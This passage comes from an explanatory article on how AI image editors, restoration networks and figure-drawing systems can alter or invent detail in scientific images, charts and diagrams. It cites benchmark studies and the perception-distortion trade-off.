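PSNR also falls when an image moves slightly. A pattern of black and white stripes, each ten pixels wide, would look the same after shifting sideways by one pixel but would score only 10 dB. Harmless shifts probably don't explain the whole effect of Edit-R1, because two measures based on broader visual features, LPIPS and DINO, also got worse for both models. Shifts may matter more for OpenAI's GPT-Image-1, which had the highest overall editing score on ImgEdit-Bench but a PSNR of only 12.2 dB, or a typical error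 of about 25%.

### Why reward models miss small changes

An AI judge can miss changes outside the edited area even when told to check for them. Wu and colleagues gave a judge 100,000 pairs of original and edited images, along with the edit masks, and told it to compare the unedited regions pixel by pixel and be strict. Its scores had almost no correlation with PSNR, a measure of pixel-level similarity (r = 0.039, where 1 would be a perfect correlation), and it gave some badly altered images 9 or 10 out of 10.

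Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PreserveReward*, attribute such failures to judging the scene as a whole. A model that checks whether the same objects are present can overlook a change in their texture or markings. A judge may also make the opposite mistake and penalise a change that the instruction required.

To address this, the researchers trained a reward model with close-ups. One copy of the model received matching crops from the original and edited images, and another received both the crops and the full images. A third copy received only the full images and was trained to reproduce the judgments of the other two. In tests on EditReward-Bench, the larger version of the trained model chose the edit that people had rated as better preserving the original 84.7% of the time, compared with 54% to 65% for five earlier reward models.

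Li and colleagues achieved modest gains by training Qwen-Image-2.1 with the new model as a reward. Its score for avoiding unrequested changes rose from 8.86 to 8.99 out of 10 on GEdit-Bench, and its consistency score rose from 3.67 to 4.07 out of 5 on KRIS-Bench. Four of the five earlier reward models lowered the GEdit-Bench score, which suggests that a poor reward model can make the problem worse. However, another AI model, GPT-6.1-Sol, assigned all these scores. They show fewer noticeable changes, but they can't show whether the brightness of untouched areas became more accurate.

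Measuring pixels directly can also miss the erasure of a faint band if the threshold suits everyday photographs. *EditAgent* (2026), which describes an automated editing system, counts a pixel as visibly changed if its colour changes by more than 8 units on a scale where black and white are 100 apart. If the brightness values in the blot example are on that scale, erasing the faint band changes its pixels by only 5 units, so the count stays at zero. The system also produces a map that is black only where pixels are unchanged, so the erased band would be visible on the map.

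### Tests on medical images and micrographs

General editing models are typically built for natural or design images, according to *S1-Omni-Image* (2026), which introduces a model for scientific images. A few studies have tested general models on medical images, and one of these studies includes micrographs.

Lai, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *MieDB-100k*, assembled ten types of image, including CT, MRI and X-ray scans and micrographs of cells, bacteria and yeast. In one task, the instruction was to colour a particular structure, such as an organ or a tumour. The researchers then measured PSNR everywhere outside the correct area:

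| Model | PSNR outside the structure | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-1 | 16.3 dB | 15% |
| FLUX.1 Kontext | 15.4 dB | 17% |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 15.4 dB | 17% |
| Nano Banana Pro | 12.8 dB | 23% |
| OmniGen2 | 11.9 dB | 25% |
| OmniGen2 after training on medical edits | 28.1 dB | 4% |

These errors overstate how much the models redraw without being asked, because misplaced colour counts as a change to the background. Nano Banana Pro marked the structure accurately in only 20% of cases, so misplaced colour probably accounts for much of its error. But Lai and colleagues also saw it alter the background in some tasks despite explicit instructions. OmniGen2's improvement shows that suitable training can help a great deal, although some of the gain must come from placing the colour correctly.

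Chen, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Med-Banana*, tested newer models by instructing them to add a disease to 1,000 healthy chest X-rays, brain MRI scans and photographs of the retina. Qwen-Image-Edit-2512 (PSNR 24.05 dB) stayed closer to the original than GPT-Image-2 (21.64 dB) or Nano Banana 2 (18.93 dB). These values cover the whole image, so they include the requested change.

Two trained medical annotators rated Qwen-Image-Edit-2512 lowest overall of the three, at 5.14 out of 10, compared with 6.91 for GPT-Image-2 and 6.69 for Nano Banana 2. They also rated it lowest for following the instruction, so it may have preserved more of the scan partly by adding too little of the disease. In *MedEBench*, Liu, He and colleagues (2025) found a similar trade-off among older models. They used 1,182 pairs of clinical images and measured similarity only outside the region to be edited. Google's Gemini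 2.0 Flash made the best edits overall but sometimes repainted large areas, which introduced subtle flaws.

These three studies show that general editing models can alter medical images well beyond what was requested. They don't show that a preference for attractive pictures is the cause, because none of them compared the same model before and after preference tuning. None of them included western blots either.

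### Keeping the edit in one place

Developers can also limit where a model makes changes. A method by He and colleagues does this without retraining, by using the model's internal signals to estimate which tokens the instruction concerns. At three of the 28 rounds of noise removal, it resets the other tokens to match the original image, with the amount of noise appropriate to that round. On the EdiVal-Bench test, the method raised Qwen-Image-Edit's consistency score for content outside the edit from 90.14 to 94.37 out of 100, and the model followed instructions as well as before. Some results looked stitched together, mainly where the unmodified model would have changed the viewpoint.

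Users can instead supply their own mask to a model designed to fill in a marked area. One such model, FLUX.1 Fill, reached 26.793 dB outside the edit in Wu and colleagues' tests. That is still a typical error of 4.6%, probably in part because the whole image passes through the encoder and decoder. Pasting the original pixels back over everything outside the mask is more reliable. Lai and colleagues did this when they used a version of FLUX.1 Fill to prepare their dataset.

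A mask does not protect detail inside the edited area. Wu and colleagues found that models sometimes smoothed away fabric patterns and roof tiles there while changing a colour. This is a particular problem when a researcher cleans the background of a blot, because any faint band lies within the area to be cleaned. To protect the band, the researcher would have to notice it first and exclude it from the mask.

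## Why can a sharper or cleaner image be less accurate?

A researcher with a grainy or blurred image may use software to remove the noise, sharpen the edges or enlarge the picture. These are all forms of restoration, which means estimating what a better recording would have shown. A restoration tool should stay faithful to the original everywhere. But noise, blur and low resolution destroy information, so many different scenes could have produced the same recording, and the tool cannot identify the right one with certainty.

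Enlargement is the simplest example. If a tool doubles an image's width and height, each pixel becomes a block of four. A pixel of brightness 80 could stand for four pixels at 80, or for two at 60 and two at 100, because both blocks have the same average. In *Global-Token U-Net with Hybrid Loss for Trustworthy Medical Image Super-Resolution*, Shang, Xu and Wang (2026) enlarged photographs of the retina eightfold in each direction, so their software had to produce 64 pixels for every one it received.

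### Averaging or choosing

In a noisy version of the made-up blot from earlier, one patch could be a faint band (brightness 75) or plain background (80), with equal probability. A tool can average the two and return 77.5, which matches neither and looks like a band of half the strength. Or it can choose one at random, which gives a crisp, believable result that is wrong half the time.

The average is always off by 2.5 steps, so its squared error is 6.25. The random choice looks more natural, but its mean squared error is twice as large, at 12.5, because its squared error is 0 when it is right and 25 when it is wrong.

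A tool could also pick the most likely scene. If plain background had a 60% chance, the tool would erase the band every time, although the band would be real in 40% of such cases. Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, showed something similar with noisy pictures of handwritten digits. They mixed in about one blank panel for every ten digits. Software that averaged the possibilities produced blurred digits. Software that picked the most probable image returned more blanks as the noise increased, probably because every digit was drawn differently while all the blanks were identical.

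### The perception–distortion trade-off

Blau and Michaeli, who presented this work at a computer vision conference in 2018, proved that the conflict is a general one. They defined distortion as the average difference between the restored image and the true one. Perceptual quality, by contrast, depends only on how closely the restored images as a group resemble real images as a group. One way to measure it is to show an ideal observer one image at a time and ask whether it is real or restored:

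P(correct answer) = ½ + ½ · d(real, restored)

Here d is the total variation distance between the two groups, which runs from 0 to 1. If d is 0, the observer can only guess, and perceptual quality is perfect. Individual images can still be wrong. A tool that ignored its input and returned a random real photograph would also leave the observer guessing.

The trade-off is then a function giving the best perceptual quality available for a permitted amount of error:

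P(D) = the smallest d(real, restored) among all tools with average error of at most D

Allowing more error can never make P(D) worse, since every tool that meets the stricter limit also meets the looser one. Blau and Michaeli also proved that the curve is convex for most standard choices of d, so it is steepest where the error is lowest. A tool that is already close to the minimum error must lose a lot of realism to become slightly more accurate. The tradeoff exists for any measure of distortion, so a better measure than PSNR might reduce the conflict but would not remove it.

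For squared error, they could also put a limit on the cost. Suppose a tool chooses at random from all the scenes that fit the recording, giving each its correct probability. The true scene and the tool's choice are then two independent draws from the same set. Each differs from the set's average by the minimum error, D_min, and these two errors add up:

Error of the random choice = D_min + D_min = 2 · D_min

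A tool can therefore achieve perfect perceptual quality with at most twice the minimum mean squared error, a loss of about 3 dB of PSNR. This limit applies to the best possible tool, and real ones can do much worse. The calculation assumes that the tool has the correct probabilities, which a program trained on holiday photographs is unlikely to have for a micrograph. The limit also does not cover preference tuning, which rewards images that people like and not just images that look real.

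Blau and Michaeli compared 16 programs that enlarge photographs fourfold. None combined very low error with very high perceptual quality. Among the programs closest to the limit of what is achievable on both measures together, those with better perceptual quality had larger errors. But a program far from that limit can improve on both, so a sharper image isn't always less accurate.

### A worked example

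The extra error can be much smaller than the maximum. Suppose the true brightness of a pixel, X, varies around zero with a variance of 1, and the detector adds noise that also has a variance of 1. Both follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. The recording is Y = X + noise, with a variance of 2. A tool that sees only Y could return any of these:

| Estimate | Variance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
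| The recording itself, Y | 2 | 1.0 |
| The best average guess, Y/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A random plausible sample, Y/2 plus new noise of variance 0.5 | 1 | 1.0 |
| The rescaled guess, Y/√2 | 1 | 0.586 |
| A random value unrelated to Y | 1 | 2.0 |

The best average guess has the lowest error but only half the variance of the real scene, which would look like low contrast or blur across a whole image. The random sample has the right variance but twice the error, and is no more accurate than the noisy recording it was meant to improve. If the noise were weaker, the sample would look cleaner than the recording but be less accurate.

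Rescaling the average guess also restores the right variance, at a much lower cost. Freirich, Michaeli and Meir (2021), in *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space*, found the formula for the lowest squared error that a tool with perfect perceptual quality can achieve:

D(0) = D* + (P*)²

D* is the error of the best average guess. P* measures how far the distribution of those guesses is from the distribution of real scenes. In this example, P* is the difference between the two standard deviations, 1 − √0.5, or about 0.293. Adding its square, 0.086, to the D* of 0.5 gives 0.586, as in the table.

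Rescaling works like a contrast adjustment. For a recorded value of 2, the average guess is 1 and the rescaled guess is 1.41. The adjustment adds no randomness, but it exaggerates every departure from the mean, including those caused by noise, so a weak fluctuation can look like a more definite structure.

Many image generators restore pictures by random sampling, but Freirich and colleagues conclude that this is often not the best strategy. In the kind of image they analysed, sampling is optimal only if the recording determines some components of the scene exactly and contains no information about the others. The ambiguous patch on the blot is in the second group, because the recording does not favour the band over the background or the reverse. Rescaling cannot help there, and a realistic result has to be a guess.

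### From uncertainty to invented detail

Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues (2024), in *Looks Too Good To Be True*, extended the theory from the size of the errors to their unpredictability. They started with the uncertainty that remains after someone has seen the recording:

U = e^(2h/d) / (2πe)

Here h is the entropy of the scenes that fit the recording, which measures how widely they are spread, and d is the number of values in the image. For a single Gaussian value, U is the variance, which is 0.5 in the example above. Cohen and colleagues proved that a tool with perfect perceptual quality must have errors whose uncertainty is at least twice U.

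Their "at least" doesn't contradict Blau and Michaeli's "at most", because they define perceptual quality more strictly. The restored images have to match the range of possible scenes for each recording as well as for the whole collection. The rescaled guess fails this test because it always returns 1.41 for a recorded value of 2, while the true values are spread around 1. The random sample passes, and the uncertainty of its error is 1.0, twice the minimum.

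Cohen and colleagues then tested programs that enlarge photographs or fill in missing areas, and none combined low uncertainty with high perceptual quality. They had to use an upper bound on the uncertainty because entropy is very hard to estimate for whole images. They also interpret greater uncertainty as more hallucination, or invented detail, which is reasonable but goes a little beyond the mathematics. An unpredictable error could be a false blood vessel or a different pattern of grain, and the theorem doesn't distinguish between them.

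### Why common scores can favour false detail

Scoring an image against a good reference can miss invented detail, because most scores average over the whole picture. For example, a scan of 256 by 256 pixels might be perfect except for one false structure, 24 pixels square, where the brightness is off by 20% of the full range. Its PSNR would be 34.5 dB. A slightly blurred scan with a typical error of 3% everywhere and no false structure scores worse, at 30.5 dB.

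*HalluGen* (Kim, Tregidgo and colleagues, 2025) reports real examples of this problem, including brain scans and photographs of industrial parts. PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS (a measure based on features learned by a neural network) all gave better scores to restorations with false detail than to slightly blurred but correct images.

To test such scores systematically, the researchers needed images with known errors. They took 1,450 brain MRI images and degraded them to imitate a cheaper, weaker scanner. A diffusion model then restored each one three times, once normally and twice with errors planted in one to three small patches. Some errors contradicted the degraded scan. Others were consistent with it, so shrinking and blurring the false image would nearly reproduce that scan. Two experts tried to separate the planted errors from ordinary restorations and were right 50.5% of the time, no better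 than guessing.

The table shows how well different scores separated the 4,350 images, measured by AUC. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen image with planted errors gets a worse score than an ordinary restoration. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and a lower value means that the false image tends to get the better score.

| Score | Errors that contradict the scan | Errors that fit the scan |
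|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| SSIM | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| MS-SSIM (SSIM at several scales) | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| LPIPS | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| DISTS (also based on learned features) | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| SHAFE, with features from a medical model | 0.81 | 0.75 |

Kim and colleagues designed SHAFE to give extra weight to the patches that differ most from the reference. They also hand-labelled 300 restorations from three existing programs, on which a version of SHAFE scored 0.79, compared with 0.58 for PSNR and 0.42 for LPIPS. SHAFE's advantage suggests that averaging is a large part of the problem. But even the hand labels are uncertain. When two experts marked false regions in 50 images, their agreement was low (a kappa of 0.30). And because the researchers planted most of the errors themselves, the dataset can't be used to estimate how often restoration tools add false detail.

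A laboratory often has no reference image, since it would not need restoration if it did. It can instead degrade the restored image again and compare the result with the recording. Shang and colleagues did this by shrinking their enlarged retinal photographs. Two diffusion-based methods had a higher PSNR against the true photographs than the researchers' own method, but they were less faithful to the small input image. This check is useful, but it can only expose detail that contradicts the recording, so a false blood vessel that disappears when the image shrinks would pass.

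Kim and colleagues also trained a detector that uses only the degraded scan and the restoration. Its AUC was 0.91 for errors that contradicted the scan and 0.77 for errors that were consistent with it. The 0.77 is better than chance because the detector can learn what brains usually look like. It would therefore be less useful for an unusual brain, where a surprising structure may be real.

### The case for restoring microscope images

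Despite these risks, biologists have a good reason to restore images, because the light they use to see living cells can harm the cells. In fluorescence microscopy, strong or prolonged light destroys the fluorescent labels and can produce reactive oxygen compounds that damage DNA and proteins. A dimmer light or a shorter exposure protects the cell but gives a noisier image, so without restoration the researcher may have to risk damaging the cell to get a clear picture.

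Buhn, Adunur and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of deep learning approaches for extreme low-SNR image restoration*, published in the journal *GigaScience*, measured how well software can recover such images. They photographed each specimen twice, once with a very short exposure and once with a long one. For most specimens, the short exposure was 1 millisecond and the long one 100 to 600 milliseconds. This gave them 17,568 pairs of image crops in 15 datasets, covering several tissues as well as structures such as mitochondria. They kept a tenth of each dataset for testing and compared five methods, using the long exposure as the reference. These are the averages across the 15 datasets, with typical errors calculated from the PSNR:

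| Method | What it learns from | PSNR | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restoration | – | 19.9 dB | 10.1% |
| SSPG | Noisy images only | 25.0 dB | 5.6% |
| SN2N | Noisy images only | 25.1 dB | 5.5% |
| Noise2Fast | The single image it is restoring | 25.9 dB | 5.1% |
| CARE | Pairs of noisy and clean images | 25.9 dB | 5.1% |
| Restormer | Pairs of noisy and clean images | 28.2 dB | 3.9% |

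Every method improved the PSNR in all 15 datasets, and Restormer did best in each. So restored images can be both cleaner and far more accurate than the recordings they came from. The benefit varied a good deal, though. Restormer raised the PSNR by 11.1 dB on one set of fish gill images but by only 2.7 dB on earthworm tissue, where the typical error was still about 10%.

The scores also don't show whether absolute brightness was preserved, because Buhn and colleagues adjusted the brightness of the images to minimise the error before scoring them. The software made some neighbouring crops lighter or darker than others, which left visible seams when the researchers joined them. They developed a way to even out these differences, but a biologist who uses brightness to estimate the amount of protein would need to check separately that the brightness is accurate. Buhn and colleagues warn that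 tiny distortions can change a biological interpretation while hardly affecting PSNR or SSIM. Their specimens were prepared slides, so performance on moving, living cells may differ.

Developers can lower the risk of invented detail by choosing their method carefully. In *A toolkit for generating virtual brightfield images of histological and immunohistochemical stains*, Whitmarsh, Al Sa’d and colleagues (2026) sharpened simulated images of stained tissue with NAFNet, a deterministic network, which always gives the same output for the same input. They avoided diffusion models and generative adversarial networks (GANs) because both can produce photorealistic images at the expense of accuracy. A GAN trains one network to make images that another can't distinguish from real ones. The team trained NAFNet by penalising differences from real images in brightness, local structure and the sharpness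 of edges.

Another laboratory can rerun a deterministic network and get the same image, which is a practical advantage. But the network can still make the same error every time, as the deterministic software that turned faint digits into blanks did.

### Realistic fibres, roots and rocks

Sordo, Chagnon and colleagues (2025) at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory tested whether generative models can produce scientifically useful images, for example to enlarge a small dataset. Their paper, *Synthetic Scientific Image Generation with VAE, GAN, and Diffusion Model Architectures*, used 937 X-ray images of a fibre composite, 375 scans of plant roots and 502 X-ray images of rock sediment. The researchers collected roughly 1,000 to 2,000 images from each model and evaluated them with four automatic scores and expert judgment.

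StyleGAN, a generative adversarial network (GAN), produced some of the most coherent images. OpenAI's DALL-E 2, a diffusion model, made realistic variations and edits but generally struggled to combine realism with scientific accuracy. The comparison was uneven because Sordo and colleagues trained the GANs on the scientific images but used the diffusion models unmodified. Those models are also several generations old. The study therefore shows how general-purpose tools performed without special training, but it doesn't establish which type of model is better.

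In the study's tests on fibre images, an editor called InstructPix2Pix had a high structural similarity score (SSIM) but produced some of the least realistic results, so it may have kept the fine structure while getting the content wrong. Peter Andeer, a biologist and co-author, told Berkeley Lab that he and several colleagues had failed to pick out the real root images from sets that included generated ones. Berkeley Lab's account doesn't give a success rate, but his remark suggests that even people who work with such images can't rely on realism as a sign of accuracy.

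Sordo and colleagues tested generation and editing, where the model has much more freedom than in restoration. Their results are weak evidence about a network like Restormer, which has learned from matched pairs of recordings. They are more relevant to what might happen if someone pasted a micrograph into a consumer image tool and asked for a sharper version.

### Laboratory methods, photo enhancers and phone cameras

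"Enhanced" can therefore describe very different procedures. A laboratory can test a restoration method on pairs of recordings from its own microscope, measure the error, and report the software version and settings. This makes restoration part of the experiment, and some journals' restrictions on AI images exempt AI used as a research method. However, the validation only covers similar conditions. Buhn and colleagues caution that a network trained on too narrow a set of images may fail on others. The validation also has to match the purpose, since a method that preserves the number of cell nuclei may still erase a faint protein signal.

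A general photo enhancer usually comes without any such test. Its developer may have trained it on everyday photographs, where inventing plausible hair or leaves does little harm. It has no sound basis for deciding whether a faint smear on a blot is a band. The result might still be accurate, but the author can't know that without a better recording of the same blot.

Researchers sometimes photograph gels, culture plates, plants or wounds with phones, which adds a further difficulty because much of a phone's image processing is automatic. Before saving a picture, a modern phone typically merges several exposures, reduces noise, sharpens edges and adjusts contrast differently in different parts of the image. Two equally dark bands could differ in brightness in the saved image if one lies near a bright reflection. A researcher who never opened editing software might then submit a file with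 nonlinear adjustments, which the *Journal of Cell Biology*'s rules would require them to disclose.

The phone usually also compresses the picture, which discards more information. *An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory* (2026) describes how Blau and Michaeli extended their trade-off between accuracy and realism to compression, where file size is a third factor. Ordinary JPEG compression mostly removes fine detail or adds blocky patterns, but a method designed to produce realistic images could fill the gaps with plausible texture.

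A phone photograph can still be useful. For example, the processing will probably preserve the difference between a plate with bacterial colonies and one without. To measure brightness or colour, the researcher could include a strip of known greys or colours in the picture and check whether the phone reproduced them correctly. This would reveal a general shift in tone or colour, but the phone could still have removed a faint spot elsewhere in the picture as noise.

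## Do attractive AI diagrams and restyled plots get the science right?

A bad redrawing of a diagram or plot leaves the underlying data intact, but it can give readers a wrong label, a wrong value or an arrow that points the wrong way, and a professional finish makes such errors easy to miss. *It looks sexy but it's wrong* (Ziman, Saharan and colleagues, 2025) shows biomedical pictures that GPT-4o and DALL-E 3 made in March 2025. The pictures look highly polished, but to varying degrees they are factually wrong or fail to show what the illustrator wanted. Newer models do better but still make such mistakes.

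### Pixels or code

An image model generates a figure directly as pixels, while a language model can write a program that ordinary plotting or drawing software runs to produce the figure. *Charts Are Not Images* (2025) argues that this difference matters because a chart is data drawn according to rules. A valid edit changes the chart's marks, scales or legend, and the pixels change as a result.

When an image model draws a chart, nothing forces the height of a bar to match its value. The model can shift a bar, repeat a data point or misspell a label, and the only way to find out is to check the picture against the data. Plotting code calculates every height from the data. It can still use the wrong column or leave out the error bars, but a person can read the code, correct it and run it again.

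This advantage depends on running the code on the real data. A model that has only a picture of the chart must first estimate the values. *ChartJudgeBench* (2026) includes charts rebuilt from images with a data point missing or bar heights altered. In *Chart2SVG* (2026), a language model without a description of the chart's structure changed the text labels but not the shapes, so the labels no longer matched the shapes.

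Code helps less with diagrams because there is no dataset to run it on. It can specify exactly which box an arrow connects to, but somebody who understands the science has to judge whether the arrow belongs there. The review *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) rates standard result plots as the easiest figures to validate and method diagrams as harder.

### A bar chart restyled twice

Suppose a drug appears to raise the average level of a protein from 50 to 54 units, and each average has a standard error of 3. The researchers plot two bars with error bars and ask an image model for a more attractive version. The model draws the second bar 5% too tall and leaves out its error bar. The researchers also ask a language model to restyle the plotting code.

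| | Original | Restyled as an image | Restyled through code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 50 ± 3 | 50 ± 3 | 50 ± 3 |
| Treated | 54 ± 3 | 56.7, no error bar | 54 ± 3 |
| Apparent increase | 8% | 13% | 8% |

The 5% error makes the drug's effect look two-thirds larger because the difference between the bars is much smaller than the bars. The true difference of 4 units is less than its own standard error, √(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.2, so it could easily be due to chance. Readers of the original can see this from the overlapping error bars. In the image version, the treated bar rises above the untreated bar's error range, and readers can't see how uncertain it is.

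If each unit is 10 pixels high, the bar is 27 pixels too tall. For a bar 100 pixels wide in a 1,000 by 800 pixel image, that changes about 0.3% of the pixels, so it would hardly affect a similarity score for the whole image. Someone with the original numbers could find the error by measuring the bar against the axis, if they thought to check.

In the code version, the important line might be:

`plt.bar(["Untreated", "Treated"], [50, 54], yerr=[3, 3], color="grey")`

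Restyling a plot should change its colours but not its numbers. If the model also deletes the `yerr` argument, which draws the error bars, a line-by-line comparison of the old and new code will show it. But a chart can mislead even when every number in the code is right. If the model starts the vertical axis at 45, a treated bar at 54 will look nearly twice as tall as an untreated bar at 50, because only 9 and 5 units are visible. Researchers therefore need to check the finished chart as well as the code.

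### How well the two routes work

In *Beyond Plausibility*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 image editors on charts, vector graphics, web pages and slides. They changed one property in the source code, such as a colour or line width, to produce an exact correct answer. The editors had to make the same change from the picture and a written instruction. GPT-Image-2 scored 47 out of 100 over 1,740 tasks, and the best downloadable model, FireRed-Edit, scored 22. Like PSNR, the test penalises harmless shifts in position, so a low score doesn't always mean the data changed.

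Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Pixels or Code?*, compared the two routes directly on 1,573 tasks involving charts, diagrams and documents. Many tasks had consequences that the instruction didn't mention. For example, raising a dashboard's alert threshold from 80 to 90 means that a reading of 86 no longer counts as a warning, so the number of alerts should fall too. Every system received only a picture and an instruction, and an AI judge checked the results:

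| System | Requested changes made | Consequences updated | Other content preserved | Visual quality (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-2 (pixels) | 73.0% | 52.7% | 91.6% | 4.47 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol (code) | 80.6% | 66.4% | 92.5% | 4.06 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol with Codex (code, revised after viewing) | 82.5% | 69.8% | 95.7% | 4.43 |

The image model produced the best-looking results but the fewest correct updates, and the coding agent's results looked almost as good. Access to the real source code also helped. On a subset of 316 tasks, DeepSeek-Flash, a smaller coding model, preserved 95.9% of the other content with the code, up from 84.2% without it, and its visual quality score rose from 4.02 to 4.63. Access to the code helped much less with the further changes that an edit required. Stating those changes in the instruction worked better, raising GPT-Image-2's success rate on them from 55.1% to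 86.8%. A researcher who asks for a change to a figure would do well to list everything that should change with it.

AI judges can miss unrequested changes in charts too. For *AnnoBench*, Rahat-uz-Zaman, Rahman and colleagues (2026) asked models to add notes and highlights to charts. When the models worked on images, they sometimes invented marks or moved existing ones to make room for a label. When the models edited code in the D3 charting library, the best AI judge agreed fairly well with human raters on whether the original chart was intact (a correlation of 0.72). Agreement was much lower for images (0.39), which the judges tended to overrate. Some code in formats other than D3 still failed to run after three attempts at repair.

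### Systems that draw figures for papers

*PaperBanana* (Zhu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that draws method diagrams from a paper's text. One AI model finds example diagrams, a second writes a detailed description of the new one, and a third revises the description to follow a style guide. An image model then draws the diagram. A critic compares it with the text and requests corrections, for three rounds.

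The test used 292 papers from the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. An AI judge compared each AI-generated diagram with the human-drawn one on faithfulness, conciseness, readability and aesthetics. A win earned 100 points, a tie 50 and a loss 0, so a score of 50 means the AI diagram was rated equal to the human one. Faithfulness and readability decided the overall winner, and conciseness and aesthetics only broke ties.

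With Nano Banana Pro as the image model, PaperBanana scored 72.1 for aesthetics, 45.8 for faithfulness and 60.2 overall, so it beat the human diagrams despite being slightly less faithful. The most common errors were arrows that started or ended in the wrong place or pointed the wrong way, and the critic often missed them. The judge's faithfulness verdicts agreed only moderately with people's (a Kendall's tau of 0.43, where 1 is perfect agreement).

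PaperBanana draws statistical plots by writing Python code rather than using an image model. When Zhu and colleagues tried an image model for these plots, the results were more readable and attractive but less faithful. The image model handled simple plots well, but in dense ones it made up numbers and repeated elements.

A rival system, AutoIllustrate, builds diagrams from editable shapes. In *The Agentic Scientist* (2026), it scored 37.5 overall on the same set of papers, compared with 25.0 for the best version of PaperBanana, mainly because its diagrams were more faithful. PaperBanana's developers had reported a score of 60.2, so the scores evidently depend a good deal on the judge and the set-up.

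### Do accuracy and appearance conflict?

PaperBanana offers the most direct evidence that they can, because its developers tested it with and without the styling step:

| Version | Faithfulness | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|
| No styling, no critic | 39.2 | 67.4 |
| Styling, no critic | 30.7 | 72.1 |
| Styling and three rounds of criticism | 45.8 | 72.1 |

Styling made the diagrams more attractive but less faithful. Zhu and colleagues attribute the drop in faithfulness to polishing that left out technical details. Adding the critic raised faithfulness above its level before styling, without reducing the aesthetic score. But they didn't report a version with a critic and no styling, so the final diagrams may still be less accurate than they would have been without styling.

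Liao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *AIBench*, also report a trade-off. They wrote 5,704 multiple-choice questions about the methods in 300 papers, and an AI model tried to answer them from each diagram alone. A separate model scored the diagrams' appearance. The accuracy column averages their four types of question:

| Source of the diagram | Accuracy | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|
| The papers' authors | 74.8 | 51.1 |
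| GPT-Image-1.5 | 62.7 | 57.5 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 83.5 | 55.0 |
| Drawing code by Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.3 | 43.1 |
| Nano Banana Pro, guided by that code | 83.8 | 55.1 |

The code produced the most accurate diagrams and the least attractive ones. But Nano Banana Pro beat the authors' own diagrams on both measures, so accuracy and attractiveness don't always conflict. Liao and colleagues suggest that authors leave out parts that specialists take for granted, which lowers their accuracy in this test, so the lower accuracy doesn't mean that they misunderstood their own work.

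They also tried several ways of scoring appearance. One of these, the reward model PickScore, gave its highest score to the image model that people ranked last of five sources. A developer who tuned a diagram tool on PickScore might therefore not even get attractive diagrams.

*Do You Miss the Nights We Spent Crafting Figures?* (Zhao, Pang and Zhou, 2026) reports the reverse of the usual pattern. AI revised 371 figures from published papers under instructions to stick to the source, and 369 of the revisions passed the fidelity checks. On a five-point scale, ratings for clarity rose by 0.43 and ratings for aesthetic coherence fell by 0.11. A single AI model supplied the ratings, so the small fall in particular may not reflect what readers would think.

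Most of these tests used papers about AI. *Faithful, Enriched, and Precise* (2026) instead tested 1,300 illustrations from the natural sciences, including biology and medicine, and found that labels were weakest. GPT Image 2 scored 81% on the required objects, 57% on the relations between them, and 39% on the required text. About half of the text it produced had no basis in the prompt or the original figure. Some of that text may have been harmless, but a reader new to the subject couldn't easily tell which.

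### Finding an error and repairing it

In *Towards Characterizing Scientific Image Utility and Upgradability*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI can check scientific figures and fix their errors. They built a benchmark called SIU2A by using an image editor to plant errors in 600 scientific images, such as charts and labelled diagrams. The errors were altered details, missing elements, false additions and swaps. Ten experts helped check the results, leaving 400 difficult cases and 1,200 simpler ones.

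In the first stage, 11 models that interpret images had to detect the error, describe it and write instructions for repairing it. Qwen3.6-plus had the highest detection accuracy, at 82.5%, compared with 76.3% for Gemini-3.1-Pro, 56.4% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 43.1% for GPT-5.4. But no model scored above 24 out of 100 for its descriptions. Missing elements were the hardest to describe, so AI may not be reliable at catching a dropped error bar.

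Li and colleagues' own results give reason to doubt their conclusion that detection is largely solved, because a model can evidently score well without identifying what is wrong. LLaMA-3.2-90B scored 79.4% on detection but only 3.3 on description, and they found that it was strongly biased towards answering yes.

In the second stage, nine image editors received the damaged image and repair instructions written by experts. One score measured how closely the result matched the undamaged original. The other was the share of multiple-choice questions about the repaired content that the new image answered correctly:

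| Editor | Similarity to the original (0–100) | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Image-Pro | 81.6 | 68.1% |
| GPT-Image-2 | 78.6 | 66.3% |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 49.8 | 76.7% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 35.7 | 70.6% |
| Flux2-Dev | 30.2 | 63.4% |
| UniPic3 | 15.2 | 57.6% |
| Qwen-Edit | 10.5 | 54.1% |
| Step1X-Edit | 10.2 | 59.7% |
| OmniGen2 | 4.1 | 32.3% |

GPT-Image-1.5 made the most successful repairs but kept much less of the original than the two leaders, Gemini-3-Image-Pro and GPT-Image-2. Those two preserved the image well but still failed on about a third of the questions. When an AI model wrote the instructions, Gemini-3-Image-Pro's similarity score fell from 81.6 to 18.1 and GPT-Image-2's from 78.6 to 15.7. These tools are much more useful to someone who already knows what is wrong. The errors were artificial, though, so we can't tell from the scores how often real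 figures contain them or how well AI would repair those.

### The case for AI illustration

Many researchers can't draw a good diagram or afford an illustrator. In a 2026 *Nature* careers article that Dementia Researcher reposted, the ethicist Sebastian Porsdam Mann says AI has "huge" potential to help them, because it could make illustration available to everyone at a fraction of the time and cost. The article also cites an analysis of eight million graphics, which found that papers with greater scientific impact tend to include more diagrams. This is only a correlation, but a clear diagram surely helps readers. The tools have also improved since 2024, when one drew a rat with four testes for a published paper.

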